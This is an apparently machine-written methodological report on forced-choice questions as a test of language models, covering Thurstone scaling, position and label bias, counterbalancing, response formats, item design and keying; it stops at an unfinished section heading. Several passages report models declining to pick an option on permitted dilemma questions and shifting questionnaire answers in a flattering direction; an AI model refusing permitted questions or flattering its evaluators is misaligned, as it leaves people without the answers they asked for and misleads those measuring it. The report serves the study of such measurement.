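# Forced-choice questions as a test of language models: design, order controls and validity

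## What a forced-choice question measures and where the method comes from

A forced-choice question asks the respondent to pick one option from a fixed list, usually of two, that doesn't include "neither" or "it depends". Psychologists put such questions to people long before computers could answer them. Researchers now put them to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to find out what a model knows, which side it takes when two values conflict, or which of two texts is better. The answers are easy to collect and count, but it is much harder to establish what they measure.

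*Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, 2026) includes a complete forced-choice item. The model first receives a system message, a standing instruction that precedes the conversation, which reads "You are a helpful assistant." The user then gives the model a context and two sentences and asks which sentence is better in that context. The context is "Who did Phil give a book to?" Sentence A is "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR." Sentence B is "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator." Capitals mark stress. The model must reply with one letter.

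The raw result is that letter, say A. The letter alone doesn't show whether the model answered correctly, because Pasternak ran every question twice, and in the other run A stood for the sentence that stresses BOOK. The scorer must look up which sentence the letter stood for in that run before recording that the model picked the right one. The right sentence here stresses the senator, because the question is about the recipient. In the rest of this report, an *item* is one question with its options, a *draw* is one answer the model gives to an item, and the *labels* are the letters A and B.

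### How a model arrives at a letter

A language model handles text in tokens, pieces about the length of a short word. It assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, based on the preceding text. After the words "My answer is", nearly all of the probability should go to "A" and "B", perhaps 0.7 to one and 0.3 to the other. Pasternak read these token probabilities directly for seventeen models. Many commercial services return only text, so a tester has to ask the model the same question repeatedly and count how often it answers with each letter.

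The count depends on a setting called temperature, which governs how much randomness enters when the program draws the next token. If only two letters are in play and $p$ is the model's original probability of A, then at temperature $T$ the program draws A with probability

$$\frac{p^{1/T}}{p^{1/T} + (1-p)^{1/T}}$$

With $p = 0.7$, the model chooses A on 70 per cent of draws at a temperature of 1, about 84 per cent at 0.5, and practically all of them near zero. A hundred identical answers at temperature zero could therefore come from a mild leaning or a strong one. Testers also cannot always set the temperature. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, found no temperature control on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

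Many current models can also write out reasoning before they answer, and the probability of A then depends on what that reasoning happens to contain. Models differ in how often they reason about a one-letter question. In tests by Won and colleagues at the highest effort setting, Opus 4.8 did so on 127 of 720 draws and Claude Sonnet 5 on 598 of 720.

A model has only its training and its context to draw on. The context consists of the system message, the user's messages, and the model's own earlier replies in the same conversation. Nothing carries over to the next conversation unless the software around the model stores notes and pastes them in. A tester can therefore ask one model the same question thousands of times. A person remembers the first answer and may repeat it to be consistent, whereas a model starts from the same state each time it is given a *fresh context*, a new conversation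 with no earlier questions or answers in it. Won and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5 about eighteen dilemmas, 200 times each, and got a valid letter in all 3,600 calls.

Models don't always choose, because the prompt can only ask them to. Without a system message, Opus 4.8 declined to choose on 85 of 720 draws. When Won and colleagues added a system message like those used for software agents, the refusals fell to zero. Scoring can also miss refusals. On one dilemma, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused or hedged on 26 of 40 draws, with replies such as "I cannot reduce this choice to A or B", and the team's first scoring program extracted a letter from that text and counted it as a choice.

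### What the method was for

Psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to sensations, supplied the oldest version. Someone who compares the same two weights many times over doesn't always give the same answer. In 1927 Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, turned this nuisance into the data. He supposed that each specimen (a weight, a shade of grey, a sample of handwriting) produces an impression that fluctuates from one occasion to the next around a typical value, and that the observer picks whichever impression is stronger at that moment. The closer together two specimens lie, the more often the verdict flips, so the proportion of picks gives the distance between them. In the simplest case, where all specimens fluctuate equally and independently,

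$$S_1 - S_2 = \sqrt{2}\, z(p)$$

where $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the positions of the two specimens on the scale, $p$ is the proportion of judgments in favour of specimen 1, and $z(p)$ is the point on the standard normal curve with that proportion below it. The unit is the spread of a single specimen's impressions. A specimen that wins half the time lies level with its rival, and one that wins 76 per cent of the time lies one unit above it.

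Thurstone allowed no "equal" judgments, so a near-tie shows up as a proportion close to one half. His method also depends on inconsistent judgments. If one specimen wins every time, $z(p)$ is infinite and the distance between the two is unknown. The same problem arises when a language model gives the same answer on every draw. In *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*, Thurstone described the ideal case as a single observer who judges every pair several hundred times. Few people will sit through that, but a model can do it in minutes. *The Measurement of Value* describes how he applied the same law beyond sensations, to scale the seriousness of offences.

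Later psychophysicists forced the choice for a different reason. When people are asked whether they see a faint light, their answer depends on both their eyesight and how ready they are to say yes. Signal detection theory, developed in the 1950s, treats these as two quantities. In Landy's account, *Signal Detection Theory*, the observer has a noisy measure of the evidence and says yes when it exceeds a criterion. Discriminability, written $d'$, is the distance between the average evidence with and without a signal, in units of the noise. The criterion is a separate number, which the observer can move without seeing any better or worse. A two-alternative task avoids the influence of readiness to say yes because a signal is present on every trial, in one of two places or time intervals, and the observer has to say which. Hanover College's *Forced Choice* tells students that the choice is called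 "forced" because observers who do not know the answer have to guess.

Blackwell (1952), in *Studies of psychophysical methods for measuring visual thresholds*, compared procedures and found that forced choice gave more reliable and valid thresholds than reports of "yes" and "no". However, half of all blind guesses are right, and *Are you sure?*, a paper on visual testing, estimates that this makes roughly twice as many trials necessary.

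People can show bias in two-alternative tasks, although psychophysicists often call these tasks "bias-free". Landy notes that people often favour one of the two intervals. In *The Role of Response Bias in Perceptual Learning*, Jones, Moore and colleagues (2015) asked listeners which of two tones was higher or louder. The listeners had no constant favourite, but they leaned towards whichever response had been correct on earlier trials. In one experiment the two tones were identical, so the sound could not guide the choice. These leanings cancel out in an average over all trials, and the usual bias measures miss them.

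Linguists took up forced choice to find out whether two sentences differ in acceptability. Schütze and Sprouse (2011), in *Judgment Data*, recommend it for detecting a predicted contrast because it picks up small differences and each trial is a small experiment in itself. The share of picks (80 per cent against 65 per cent, for example) only hints at the size of the difference, and it doesn't show whether both sentences are acceptable or both are bad. Schütze and Sprouse also assume that answers will split about 50/50 where no difference exists. This is reasonable for a group of people who guess in different ways, but much riskier for a single model, which may choose the same letter every time.

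Writers of personality questionnaires also had to deal with job applicants who know which answers look good. Hughes, Dunlop and colleagues (2021), in *Spotting the "Ideal" Personality Response*, describe the remedy, which is to group statements that are equally desirable in an applicant and ask which is most like the respondent. Each statement has a *keying*, a rule about which answer counts as showing which trait. It is unclear how closely the statements must match in desirability, and what counts as desirable seems to change with the job.

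Reducing a known bias in a test does not guarantee *construct validity*, the degree to which the test measures the property it is said to measure. *A Review of the Edwards Personal Preference Schedule* (Stricker, 1963) examined a decade of research on an early forced-choice questionnaire. It concluded that the format had reduced people's tendency to choose flattering answers, but that there was little reason to believe the scales measured the traits they were supposed to.

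### Three uses with language models

The example of Phil's book belongs to the kind of test where the tester knows the correct answer, so the score is accuracy, and blind guessing between two options earns 50 per cent. Pasternak wrote 282 such pairs, and the best model, Google's Gemma 4 31B, got 95.3 per cent right with one version of the prompt. Accuracy that high is strong evidence of some ability, but a shortcut can contribute to it. Pasternak therefore ran the items again without their contexts, when neither sentence should have been better. The larger models still scored slightly above chance, probably because stress falls more naturally on some words than on others, whatever the question. The gap between the scores with and without context shows that the models used the context.

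Questions about preferences or values have no answer key. Won and colleagues wrote dilemmas that set, for example, confidentiality against care or tradition against innovation, and worded them so that no law, safety rule or contract settled the matter. They sampled forty answers per dilemma, half with the labels swapped, matched each letter to its option, and recorded how often the model chose a given side. A result of 50 per cent could come from a model with no leaning or from one that always answers B, whatever option B is. The second model would also score 50 per cent on a test with correct answers, but researchers would see that score as a failure and investigate, whereas on a preference test they could mistake it for a balanced view. Researchers using a preference test therefore have to show that the model's choice follows the option when the labels and wording change. To draw conclusions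 about conduct, they also have to show that the model's behaviour elsewhere matches its choices. Won and colleagues measured only what a model reports it would choose.

Forced-choice questions can also be used to measure texts rather than the model. Someone who wants to know which of two summaries is better can show both to a model and count its picks. The model is then the measuring instrument, much as Thurstone's observers were when they compared handwriting. This use requires checking whether the model's picks agree with those of competent readers and whether they stay the same when the order of the texts is swapped.

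One item can serve more than one of these purposes. Pasternak used the two sentences about Phil to grade the models. A linguist who didn't know which sentence speakers prefer could use the models' choices as evidence about the sentences, but would first need reason to think that the models judge such sentences as speakers do.

### What else is in the answer

In all three uses the letter reflects the content of the options and several other things besides. A simple model makes the problem visible. Let $L$ be the log odds of answer A, that is, the logarithm of the probability of A divided by the probability of B. Let $d$ be the pull of the better sentence's content, and $b$ the pull towards A regardless of what A says. Then

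$$L_1 = d + b \quad \text{(better sentence is A)}, \qquad L_2 = -d + b \quad \text{(better sentence is B)}$$

Separating $d$ from $b$ requires both orders, which give $d = (L_1 - L_2)/2$ and $b = (L_1 + L_2)/2$. Pasternak's scoring rule tests whether the log probabilities of the correct letters, summed over the two orders, exceed the same sum for the wrong letters, which is equivalent to testing whether $d$ is positive.

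Suppose a model answers A with probability 0.9 when the better sentence is labelled A, and still answers A with probability 0.6 when the better sentence is labelled B. Then $d$ is about 0.9 and $b$ about 1.3. The model counts as correct on the item, but the letter influences its answer more than the content does. A tester who had seen only the first order would have reported 90 per cent for the right sentence. *Counterbalancing* means showing every item in each order equally often, so that position cannot favour one option on average.

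Because A usually comes first, the term $b$ combines a *position effect* (the option gains from its place in the list) with a *label effect* (it gains from its symbol). When $b$ outweighs $d$, the model gives the same letter in both orders regardless of the options' content, a pattern known as *letter lock*. This differs from *indifference*, which means having no preference between the options, or $d = 0$. Adding the two terms also assumes that a letter's effect is the same for every item, though it may well vary.

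The text around the options can also change the answer. When Won and colleagues translated their dilemmas from Korean into English, the share of picks for a given side moved by about 20 percentage points per dilemma, on average over eight models. The agent-style system message moved it by 17 points for Opus 4.8 and 13 for Sonnet 5, even though the dilemmas were worded the same. Earlier questions in the same conversation can shift an answer too, which is called a *question-order effect*. Swapping A and B doesn't correct for any of these effects, because they can change $d$ itself.

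## Choosing between forced choice and other formats

Showing a model both sentences about Phil's book and asking for the better one is only one way to test how it handles them. The tester could instead show one sentence at a time and ask whether it is acceptable, or ask for a rating from 1 to 7. A tester with access to token probabilities can compute how likely the model is to write each sentence in reply to "Who did Phil give a book to?", without asking it for a judgment. The tester could also let the model comment freely and have a person or a second model classify the comment.

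| Format | What it yields | Bias it invites | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Which option wins | Position and label effects | Every item needs both orders; no absolute level |
| Yes/no | A verdict on one option | A lean towards "yes" or "no" | Every question needs both wordings |
| Rating scale | A graded verdict on one option | Flattering answers, use of the middle | Marks depend on how the model uses the scale |
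| Sentence probability | How readily the model would write each sentence | A pull towards common words, short sentences and habitual style | Access to probabilities; closely matched sentences |
| Free text | An answer in the model's own words | Errors of whoever classifies it | Someone must read and classify every reply |

### Three formats on the same sentences

Pasternak ran three of these formats (forced choice, yes/no and sentence probability) on the same 282 pairs. The pairs cover six constructions in which stress decides whether a sentence fits its context. In one background, Larry's Pub serves drinks at the bar and nowhere else. "Larry's Pub only serves drinks at the BAR" follows from this, but "Larry's Pub only serves DRINKS at the bar" doesn't.

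Plain text doesn't show stress, so Pasternak marked it in eight ways: capitals, underlining in HTML (the code behind web pages), and bold, italics and emphasis in both HTML and Markdown (a simpler notation common in chatbots). This gave 2,256 pairs for each of the seventeen models from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families. The models ranged in size from 0.6 to 35 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training.

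With sentence probabilities, a model got a pair right if it gave the good sentence a higher probability than the bad one in the same context. The forced-choice rule combines both orders, so that a constant pull towards one letter cancels out. Let $a_1$ and $b_1$ be the model's probabilities of answering A and B when the good sentence is A, and $a_2$ and $b_2$ the same two probabilities when the good sentence is B. The model is right if

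$$\log a_1 + \log b_2 > \log b_1 + \log a_2$$

The yes/no rule has the same shape. With $y_g$ and $n_g$ for the probabilities of "yes" and "no" when the model sees the good sentence, and $y_b$ and $n_b$ when it sees the bad one, the model is right if

$$\log y_g + \log n_b > \log y_b + \log n_g$$

A model that leans towards "yes" equally for both sentences loses nothing by it.

Sentence probabilities beat chance in all seventeen models, and in the smaller ones they also beat both kinds of prompt. Prompting improved with model size, and forced choice generally did better than yes/no, most clearly in the larger models. A constant bias toward "yes" cancels in the scoring, so it can't explain that gap. Pasternak argues that showing the sentences side by side makes the criterion clear. "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is good English but odd as an answer, so when it appears alone, the prompt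 leaves unclear how strict the judgment should be. When both versions are shown together, they differ only in stress. Pasternak concedes that a better yes/no prompt might have narrowed the gap.

In some larger models, forced choice was also significantly more accurate than sentence probabilities. Pasternak tried two wordings of the forced-choice prompt and found this advantage in five combinations of model and wording, with a wide margin in the Gemma 4 models with 12 billion parameters or more. The three best scores all came from forced choice. This is probably because chatbots rarely use capitals or HTML tags for stress unless asked. The probability of a marked sentence therefore depends on how likely the model is to mark stress at all, as well as on where it would put the stress. A forced-choice prompt already contains the marking, so the model's tendency not to write it matters much less.

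Pasternak tested this explanation by replacing the usual markings with ten random strings of three to five symbols, each placed before the stressed word and reversed after it. Models don't normally write such strings. Accuracy fell with every method, but it fell more for sentence probabilities than for forced choice, even after correcting for their starting accuracy. Forced choice was significantly ahead in twelve combinations, up from five, while yes/no accuracy dropped to roughly chance. These results concern one feature of English, but I expect dialect, nonsense or rude language to raise the same problem.

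### Why earlier studies trusted probabilities more

Until recently the advice was to avoid prompts where possible. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compares prompting with measuring probabilities directly. For example, after "The keys to the cabinet", a tester can compare the probabilities the model gives to "is" and "are", or can quote the words in a prompt and ask which word is likely to come next. The prompt also requires the model to understand a question about language and report the result. Across six models, all small or old by present standards, the direct measurement was nearly always at least as accurate. Prompts that showed both sentences of a pair did better than prompts about one sentence. Hu and Levy concluded that failure on a prompt doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge.

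Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, found that the gap between the two methods shrinks as models grow, which they attributed to the extra work of answering the question. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models and found that probabilities gave higher accuracy below 70 billion parameters, while prompts did so from 70 billion up. Pasternak found the reversal at 12 billion, using newer models and a different kind of sentence, so the threshold is not fixed at 70 billion. A tester with a small model should run both methods on some items with known answers before trusting prompts alone.

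Sentence probabilities and prompts can both give high accuracy without being interchangeable. In the grammar test by Song and colleagues, chance-corrected agreement between the two methods was only about 0.25, where 1 is perfect. Pasternak suggests that sentence probabilities test something like production and prompts something like comprehension. If so, the choice of method depends on which ability the tester wants to measure.

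### The dispute over yes-bias

An argument about whether language models know grammar also centred on the choice of format. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, asked three OpenAI models whether each of 80 sentences was grammatically correct, ten times per sentence. Half the sentences were ungrammatical, yet 74.7 per cent of the answers were "yes". The model text-davinci-003 said yes 89.1 per cent of the time, so it was nearly always right about the grammatical sentences and wrong about most of the ungrammatical ones. Overall accuracy for the three models was 57 per cent.

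In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) raised two objections to the earlier comparison of models with people. First, they paired sentences that differed only in the grammatical feature under test and compared the probabilities the models gave them. Accuracy was then at or near the ceiling, except on sentences with nested clauses, where people also scored below chance. Second, they noted that the human participants had pressed one of two keys while the models answered freely. When they gave four models the human instructions (C for correct, N for not correct), the bias towards answering yes disappeared in all but text-davinci-002. Both of the older davinci models still scored near chance, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than the people.

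In *Reply to Hu et al* (2024), Leivada, Günther and Dentella answered that their critics had held people and models to different standards, because people had judged sentences one at a time while the models only had to rank two. When a single probability cut-off must separate all the good sentences from all the bad ones, the two davinci models' accuracy drops to about 60 per cent.

A sentence's probability depends on its length and words as well as its grammar, so a model may rank every matched pair correctly even though no single probability cut-off separates the grammatical sentences from the ungrammatical ones across the whole set. Matched pairs work well for testing whether a model is sensitive to a contrast, but they can't show that it would reject an ungrammatical sentence presented alone. Testing that requires asking about single sentences and dealing with the bias in the model's answers.

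The direction of that bias varies. On a set of medical questions in the *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark*, many models leaned towards "yes" or "maybe", which raised their scores because "yes" was the right answer unusually often. Newer models leaned less and scored lower. Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, found the opposite lean when they asked eight current models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 sol, to judge people's conduct in short stories. They asked each question in two opposite wordings, such as "Was what Finn did wrong?" and "Was what Finn did right?" Every model leaned towards "no" in all six languages. On average, the share of answers supporting a given verdict was 22 percentage points lower when the question named that verdict than when it named the opposite. Averaging over the two wordings removes this kind of lean but doubles the number of questions.

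### Rating scales and flattering answers

A rating records an absolute level, which a forced choice does not. In *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (2025), GPT-4o gave 7 out of 7 to "Rats rats rat rat rats", which is grammatical but hard to read, and 2 out of 7 to a sentence whose verb didn't agree with its subject. Ratings are less trustworthy when one end of the scale makes the respondent look better.

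Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, measured socially desirable responding in two questionnaire formats. They invented 50 people with known scores on five personality traits (agreeableness, conscientiousness, extraversion, neuroticism and openness) and had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic answer as each of them. In one format the models rated 60 statements one by one, and in the other they compared the same statements in 30 pairs. Each model completed both formats twice, once told to be honest and once told to make the best possible impression.

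The two statements in each pair had to be equally flattering. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each rated the desirability of every candidate statement 30 times from 1 to 9, and the team averaged the results. Both models also rated 100 trait words, and their ratings correlated at 0.95 with human ones. An optimisation program then paired statements about different traits, keeping the five traits equally represented. It first minimised the largest desirability gap within any pair, then reduced the remaining gaps. The largest gap in the final set was 0.18 points. One pair is "Get chores done right away" and "Make friends easily", both rated 8.07, so someone who wants to impress has no obvious choice.

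The models answered on a seven-point scale from "left much more accurate" to "right much more accurate", with "about the same" in the middle. This is a *graded* forced choice, looser than the strict kind because it allows a tie. Simply counting points would not give usable trait scores, because every point for one trait is a point lost to another and nobody could score high on all five. Okada and colleagues used a descendant of Thurstone's law instead. Each statement has a strength $\mu$, which depends on the respondent's level of the trait it describes, and the answer depends on

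$$\eta = \frac{\mu_{\text{right}} - \mu_{\text{left}}}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Six estimated thresholds divide the range of $\eta$ into seven intervals, one for each possible answer. Fitting the model to all the answers gives trait scores that can be compared between respondents.

With ratings, the instruction to impress shifted scores in the flattering direction for every model on every trait. All 45 shifts were statistically significant, compared with 4 of 45 with matched pairs. Matched pairs greatly reduced the shift for most models, but some models' scores still shifted noticeably, and a nonsignificant shift with 50 invented people isn't necessarily zero.

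A format could also reduce flattery by destroying information. For example, a model that always answered "about the same" would show no flattery. The team therefore checked how well the honest answers recovered the invented people's true scores. With matched pairs, the correlation was at least 0.5 for most models, which the team counts as acceptable, though ratings often did better. This may be partly because the rating version collected 60 answers and the paired version 30. The experiment also instructed models to flatter, and they may behave differently when unasked.

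### Which answer to record

After choosing the format, the tester has to decide what counts as the answer: the probabilities of A and B as the first token, the letter the model writes, or the letter it gives after reasoning. Probabilities take the least compute, since one call gives an exact figure. They also show second choices that sampling would rarely produce when a model strongly favours one token. For example, Gemma 4 31B put a probability of 0.995 on its top first token in the maths problems of *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026).

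Access to token probabilities can be limited. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) reports getting only the twenty most likely tokens from the commercial models GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. For models that reason before answering, it inserted an empty reasoning section and read the next token. This measures the model without its reasoning, so the result may not match what a user would see.

A more basic problem is that the model may be unlikely to begin its answer with a letter. If its most likely reply starts "I can't choose", a tester who compares the probabilities of A and B will still record a preference, even though both tokens are improbable. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, found that first-token readings badly misrepresented the written answers of chat models of the time, especially on sensitive topics where refusals were likely. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that where the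 two readings differed, the written answers were also more stable when the question's format changed.

Song and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by adding "My answer is" before reading the probabilities, which makes a letter the natural next token. The added words also make a refusal harder to express, so the combined probability of A and B without them is worth recording. *JET* (2026) drops the letters and scores each option by the probabilities of its tokens. This removes label effects, but adding up log probabilities penalizes longer options unless the tester corrects for length.

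Evidence on newer models is mixed. *QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025) reports on 32 million simulated survey answers from ten open models, some of them reasoning models. It compares first-token probabilities with having the model write one of the listed options. The probabilities matched human answers clearly less well on two German surveys, about as well on one American survey and slightly better on another. *QSTN* advises against using them, but it tested how closely the answers resembled those of human respondents, not whether either method captures the model's own answer.

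Huang and colleagues come closer to that question for models of 2026, although they compared two readings of written text rather than probabilities. They had models begin a sentence with "yes" or "no", then checked whether the rest of the sentence agreed with that word. On plain questions the two disagreed in 3.3 per cent of replies, and a closer check confirmed the reading based on the rest of the sentence in only about half of those cases. After negative questions such as "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?" they disagreed in 31.3 per cent. This was because "yes" can mean either "yes, it was wrong" or "yes, it wasn't", and usage varies between languages and between models, not because the models had changed their judgment of Finn.

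Letters avoided this trouble when each stood for a complete statement. On plain questions, judgments given as letters correlated at 0.92 across stories with judgments given as free sentences. Letters also preserved finer differences, with 49 per cent of scores at one extreme or the other, compared with 81 per cent for free sentences. Free text also required a judge, in this case Claude Sonnet 5, to classify each reply. A written letter tied to a full statement is therefore a sound default for current models, and first-token probabilities need to be checked against written answers on the same items. To test how a model behaves when it reasons, the tester should let it reason and record the final letter.

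### Ties, middle options and refusals

Strict forced choice has no option for a tie, which may be the model's real answer. Adding "no preference" or "neither" makes it possible to record a tie that would otherwise look like a random letter or the same letter every time. The risk is that the model will always choose the added option.

In a pilot study of altruism for *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025), each scenario offered a selfish, a generous and a balanced option, and every model chose the balanced one every time. Andric then wrote 17 scenarios with only two options each. The share of generous choices ranged from 48 to 85 per cent across 24 models, which at least made it possible to distinguish between the models.

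The new version also had the model advise a friend, used concrete sums of money and required a single-letter answer, so the missing middle option may not account for all of the spread. Compromise was also still available in one scenario about splitting ten dollars, where the "generous" option was an even split. The unanimous pilot result may have reflected a sincere preference for compromise or a trained habit of not taking sides. The two-option version can't distinguish between these explanations because it measures only which extreme a model prefers when compromise is unavailable.

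Models also favour middle options on ordinary scales. In tests of nine models summarised by Kreutner and colleagues, six favoured the middle significantly more when a five-point scale gave them a middle option, and eight did so with an eleven-point scale. A practical compromise is to run the strict version as the main test, repeat the items with a tie option, and report the two results separately. If a model chooses the tie on nearly every item, its strict result shows weak or hypothetical preferences at best.

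Including a refusal option makes refusals easy to count, but adding or removing the option can change the other answers. When Kreutner's team removed "don't know" from the list, 73 per cent of answers from Llama 3.3 70B remained fully stable, compared with 11 per cent from the smallest Llama model. Results from questionnaires with and without such an option are therefore hard to compare.

If the question lists no option to refuse, models may still refuse in their written answers, and how often they do so also depends on how the tester accesses the model. Dropping these refusals can distort the result. Suppose a model picks the cautious side in 60 of 100 draws, picks the bold side in 20, and refuses in 20. The cautious side gets 75 per cent of the valid answers, but its true share could be anywhere from 60 to 80 per cent, depending on what the model would have chosen in the 20 draws it refused.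 Reporting all three counts lets the reader work out that range.

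## Writing the options so that only the intended difference varies

A model's choice is evidence about a property only if the options differ in nothing else that could influence the choice. The sentences about Phil's book come close, because they contain the same words in the same order and differ only in which word is stressed. Linguists call such sentences a *minimal pair*. Options that test values can rarely be matched this closely, because an option that puts care above confidentiality has to describe a different act from the other option, and each act has its own wording, consequences and reputation.

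The tester first describes the property in one sentence, including what choosing each option would mean. Without that sentence, nobody can tell whether a difference between the options is intended or accidental. The tester then drafts two options that differ in the property but match in length, tone, concreteness and desirability. Finally, the tester checks whether any law, promise or rule of conduct settles the case by itself, since a model that only follows the rule hasn't shown a preference.

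### From a flawed item to a sound one

Suppose the property is a preference for breadth over depth: with a fixed amount of help to give, does the model spread it over many people or concentrate it on a few? A first draft might read:

> A town library has money left over. What should it do?
>
> A. Keep its much-loved reading course, which gives 10 local people 20 hours of patient teaching each.
>
> B. Launch a wider literacy scheme, against the donor's wishes.

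A model that picks A may prefer depth, but the draft supplies six other reasons for the same pick.

| Confound | In the draft | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| A rule | B goes against the donor's wishes | The money has no conditions |
| Existing or new | A continues a course, B starts one | Both courses are new |
| Amount of help | Only A states it | Both give 200 hours in total |
| Concreteness | A has people and hours, B has a "scheme" | Both have people and hours |
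| Tone | "Much-loved" and "patient" praise A | No words of praise |
| Length | 16 words against 9 | Same wording, different numbers |

With these repairs the item becomes:

> A town library has received a gift of money with no conditions. It can start one of two reading courses, which cost the same. Which should it start?
>
> A. A course that gives 10 people 20 hours of one-to-one teaching each.
>
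> B. A course that gives 40 people 5 hours of one-to-one teaching each.

Raters still need to check how desirable each option looks, as in the matched questionnaires of Okada and colleagues, because the writer of the options is a poor judge of which one looks kinder.

The numbers in the options are another possible confound. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between pairs of bare numbers, presenting each pair in both orders and with 50 wordings of the question. The models chose the higher number 70 to 79 per cent of the time, depending on the model. In the library item, the highest number, 40, belongs to the broad option. Stating the teaching time in minutes (1,200 against 300) moves the highest number to the other option without changing the trade-off. If the models' choices change,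 the digits had some influence on them.

A model might also pick A on the assumption that nobody learns to read in five hours. Rewording won't remove that assumption about teaching, but the tester can write a second item about home help for pensioners, where five hours are plainly useful, and see whether the preference holds. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) took this approach with human participants, using dilemmas about career, family and household decisions that each contained the same conflict between personal and social values.

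Readers can easily overlook a rule or disagree about whether an option breaks it, so several should check each item. *GYROval* (2026), which surveys earlier collections of dilemmas, reports that three annotators were unanimous about rule violations in 83 per cent of cases in one set and 70 per cent in another. It also describes DailyDilemmas, a collection of 1,360 dilemmas by Chiu, Jiang and Choi, who avoided settled cases by starting from actions on which a community disagreed. However, each dilemma offers a choice between acting and not acting, which introduces a new confound. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* that models were more willing than people to endorse doing nothing, even where action might help more people. Making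 both options actions, as in the library item, avoids this problem.

### Keying

Many testers now have a language model write the items, so a flaw in the instructions can affect the whole set. *Same Values, Different Languages* (2026), a study of Chinese social values, includes a template for dilemmas in which option A always leans towards a core value and option B towards an opposing value or "temptation". The study has models rate how closely option A resembles their own choice. If someone reused the items as forced choices without swapping the options in some of them, a model that favours A regardless of content would appear to hold every value on the list.

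Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, measured how much one-sided keying matters. They write the answer of respondent $i$ to item $j$ as

$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $m$ is the midpoint of the answer scale, $\theta_i$ is the respondent's level of the trait, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise. The keying $k_j$ is $+1$ for a forward item, where a high answer indicates more of the trait, and $-1$ for a reverse item, where a high answer indicates less. For neuroticism, "I worry about things" is forward and "I keep my cool" is reverse. The bias $b_i$ is the respondent's tendency to answer towards one end of the scale regardless of the item's content.

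Let $F$ be a respondent's average answer to the forward items and $R$ the average answer to the reverse items, both before any rescoring. Apart from noise, $F = \theta + b$ and $R = 2m - \theta + b$. Subtracting one from the other removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait:

$$\hat\theta = m + \frac{F - R}{2}, \qquad \hat b = \frac{F + R}{2} - m$$

The same arithmetic separates the effect of an option's content from the effect of its letter when an item is run in both orders.

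A model that answers on a scale from 1 to 5, so $m = 3$, might average 4.2 on the forward neuroticism items and 3.4 on the reverse ones. Its estimated trait is $3 + 0.4 = 3.4$, slightly above the midpoint, and its estimated bias is $3.8 - 3 = 0.8$. A tester who used only forward items would report a neuroticism of 4.2, while one who used only reverse items would flip the scale and report $6 - 3.4 = 2.6$, which is below the midpoint.

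Across many respondents, the correlation $\rho$ between $F$ and $R$ shows whether trait or bias varies more. It is negative if respondents differ mainly in the trait, because those with a high $F$ tend to have a low $R$, and positive if they differ mainly in bias, which moves both averages in the same direction. When trait and bias are independent, bias accounts for $(1 + \rho)/2$ of the variation.

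Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item personality questionnaire to 56 models, each item in a fresh context, and compared the results with those of 20,993 people. Across the five traits, the correlation ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 in people and from +0.61 to +0.81 in models. Bias therefore accounted for 9 to 16 per cent of the variation between people and 81 to 90 per cent of the variation between models. The correlations in models still ranged from +0.55 to +0.74 without the five models that gave the same number on every item.

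These shares describe differences between respondents, not how much of any one model's answer is bias, so 81 to 90 per cent shouldn't be read that way. If training had given all the models the same personality, the trait would contribute nothing to the differences, however carefully each model read the items. But that explanation fits the data poorly, because the models' estimated traits clustered near the midpoint of the scale, where a respondent who ignored the content would score.

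Internal consistency, a common check on questionnaires, fails to catch the problem. It measures whether respondents who score high on one item also score high on the others. In 29 tests of personality and risk-taking, Meyer and colleagues found that the models' consistency depended almost entirely on the share of reverse items, which are scored in the opposite direction. The correlation was −0.95, compared with −0.41 for people. When nearly all items were scored in the same direction, Cronbach's alpha, the usual index of consistency, reached 0.85 to 0.96, which most researchers would call excellent. On balanced tests, consistency fell to about zero.

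The bias shares come from five-point ratings, but the 29 tests also included choices between two lotteries. In those choices, keying means whether the risky option is A or B, and the models' consistency again disappeared when the keying was balanced. The evidence for two-option tasks is weaker because few of the tests had that form and because, in one of them, the keying coincided with whether the gambles offered gains or losses. A model that treats gains and losses differently would look biased on that test even if it ignored the letters.

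The result is also weaker for the most capable models. Ten of the 56 models were commercial ones from spring 2026, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini and Grok. They scored 0.23 on the study's index of average bias, compared with 0.48 for the open models and 0.09 for the average person. Ten models are too few for firm conclusions, the risk tests ran without reasoning, and stronger models have since appeared. Balanced keying takes little effort and remains worthwhile for any model, but the study doesn't establish that bias dominates the answers of today's best models.

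The set of items has to be balanced. In the open models, reversing the answer scale on every item left the pattern almost unchanged. With two options, counterbalancing every item achieves that balance.

### What swapping the order leaves in place

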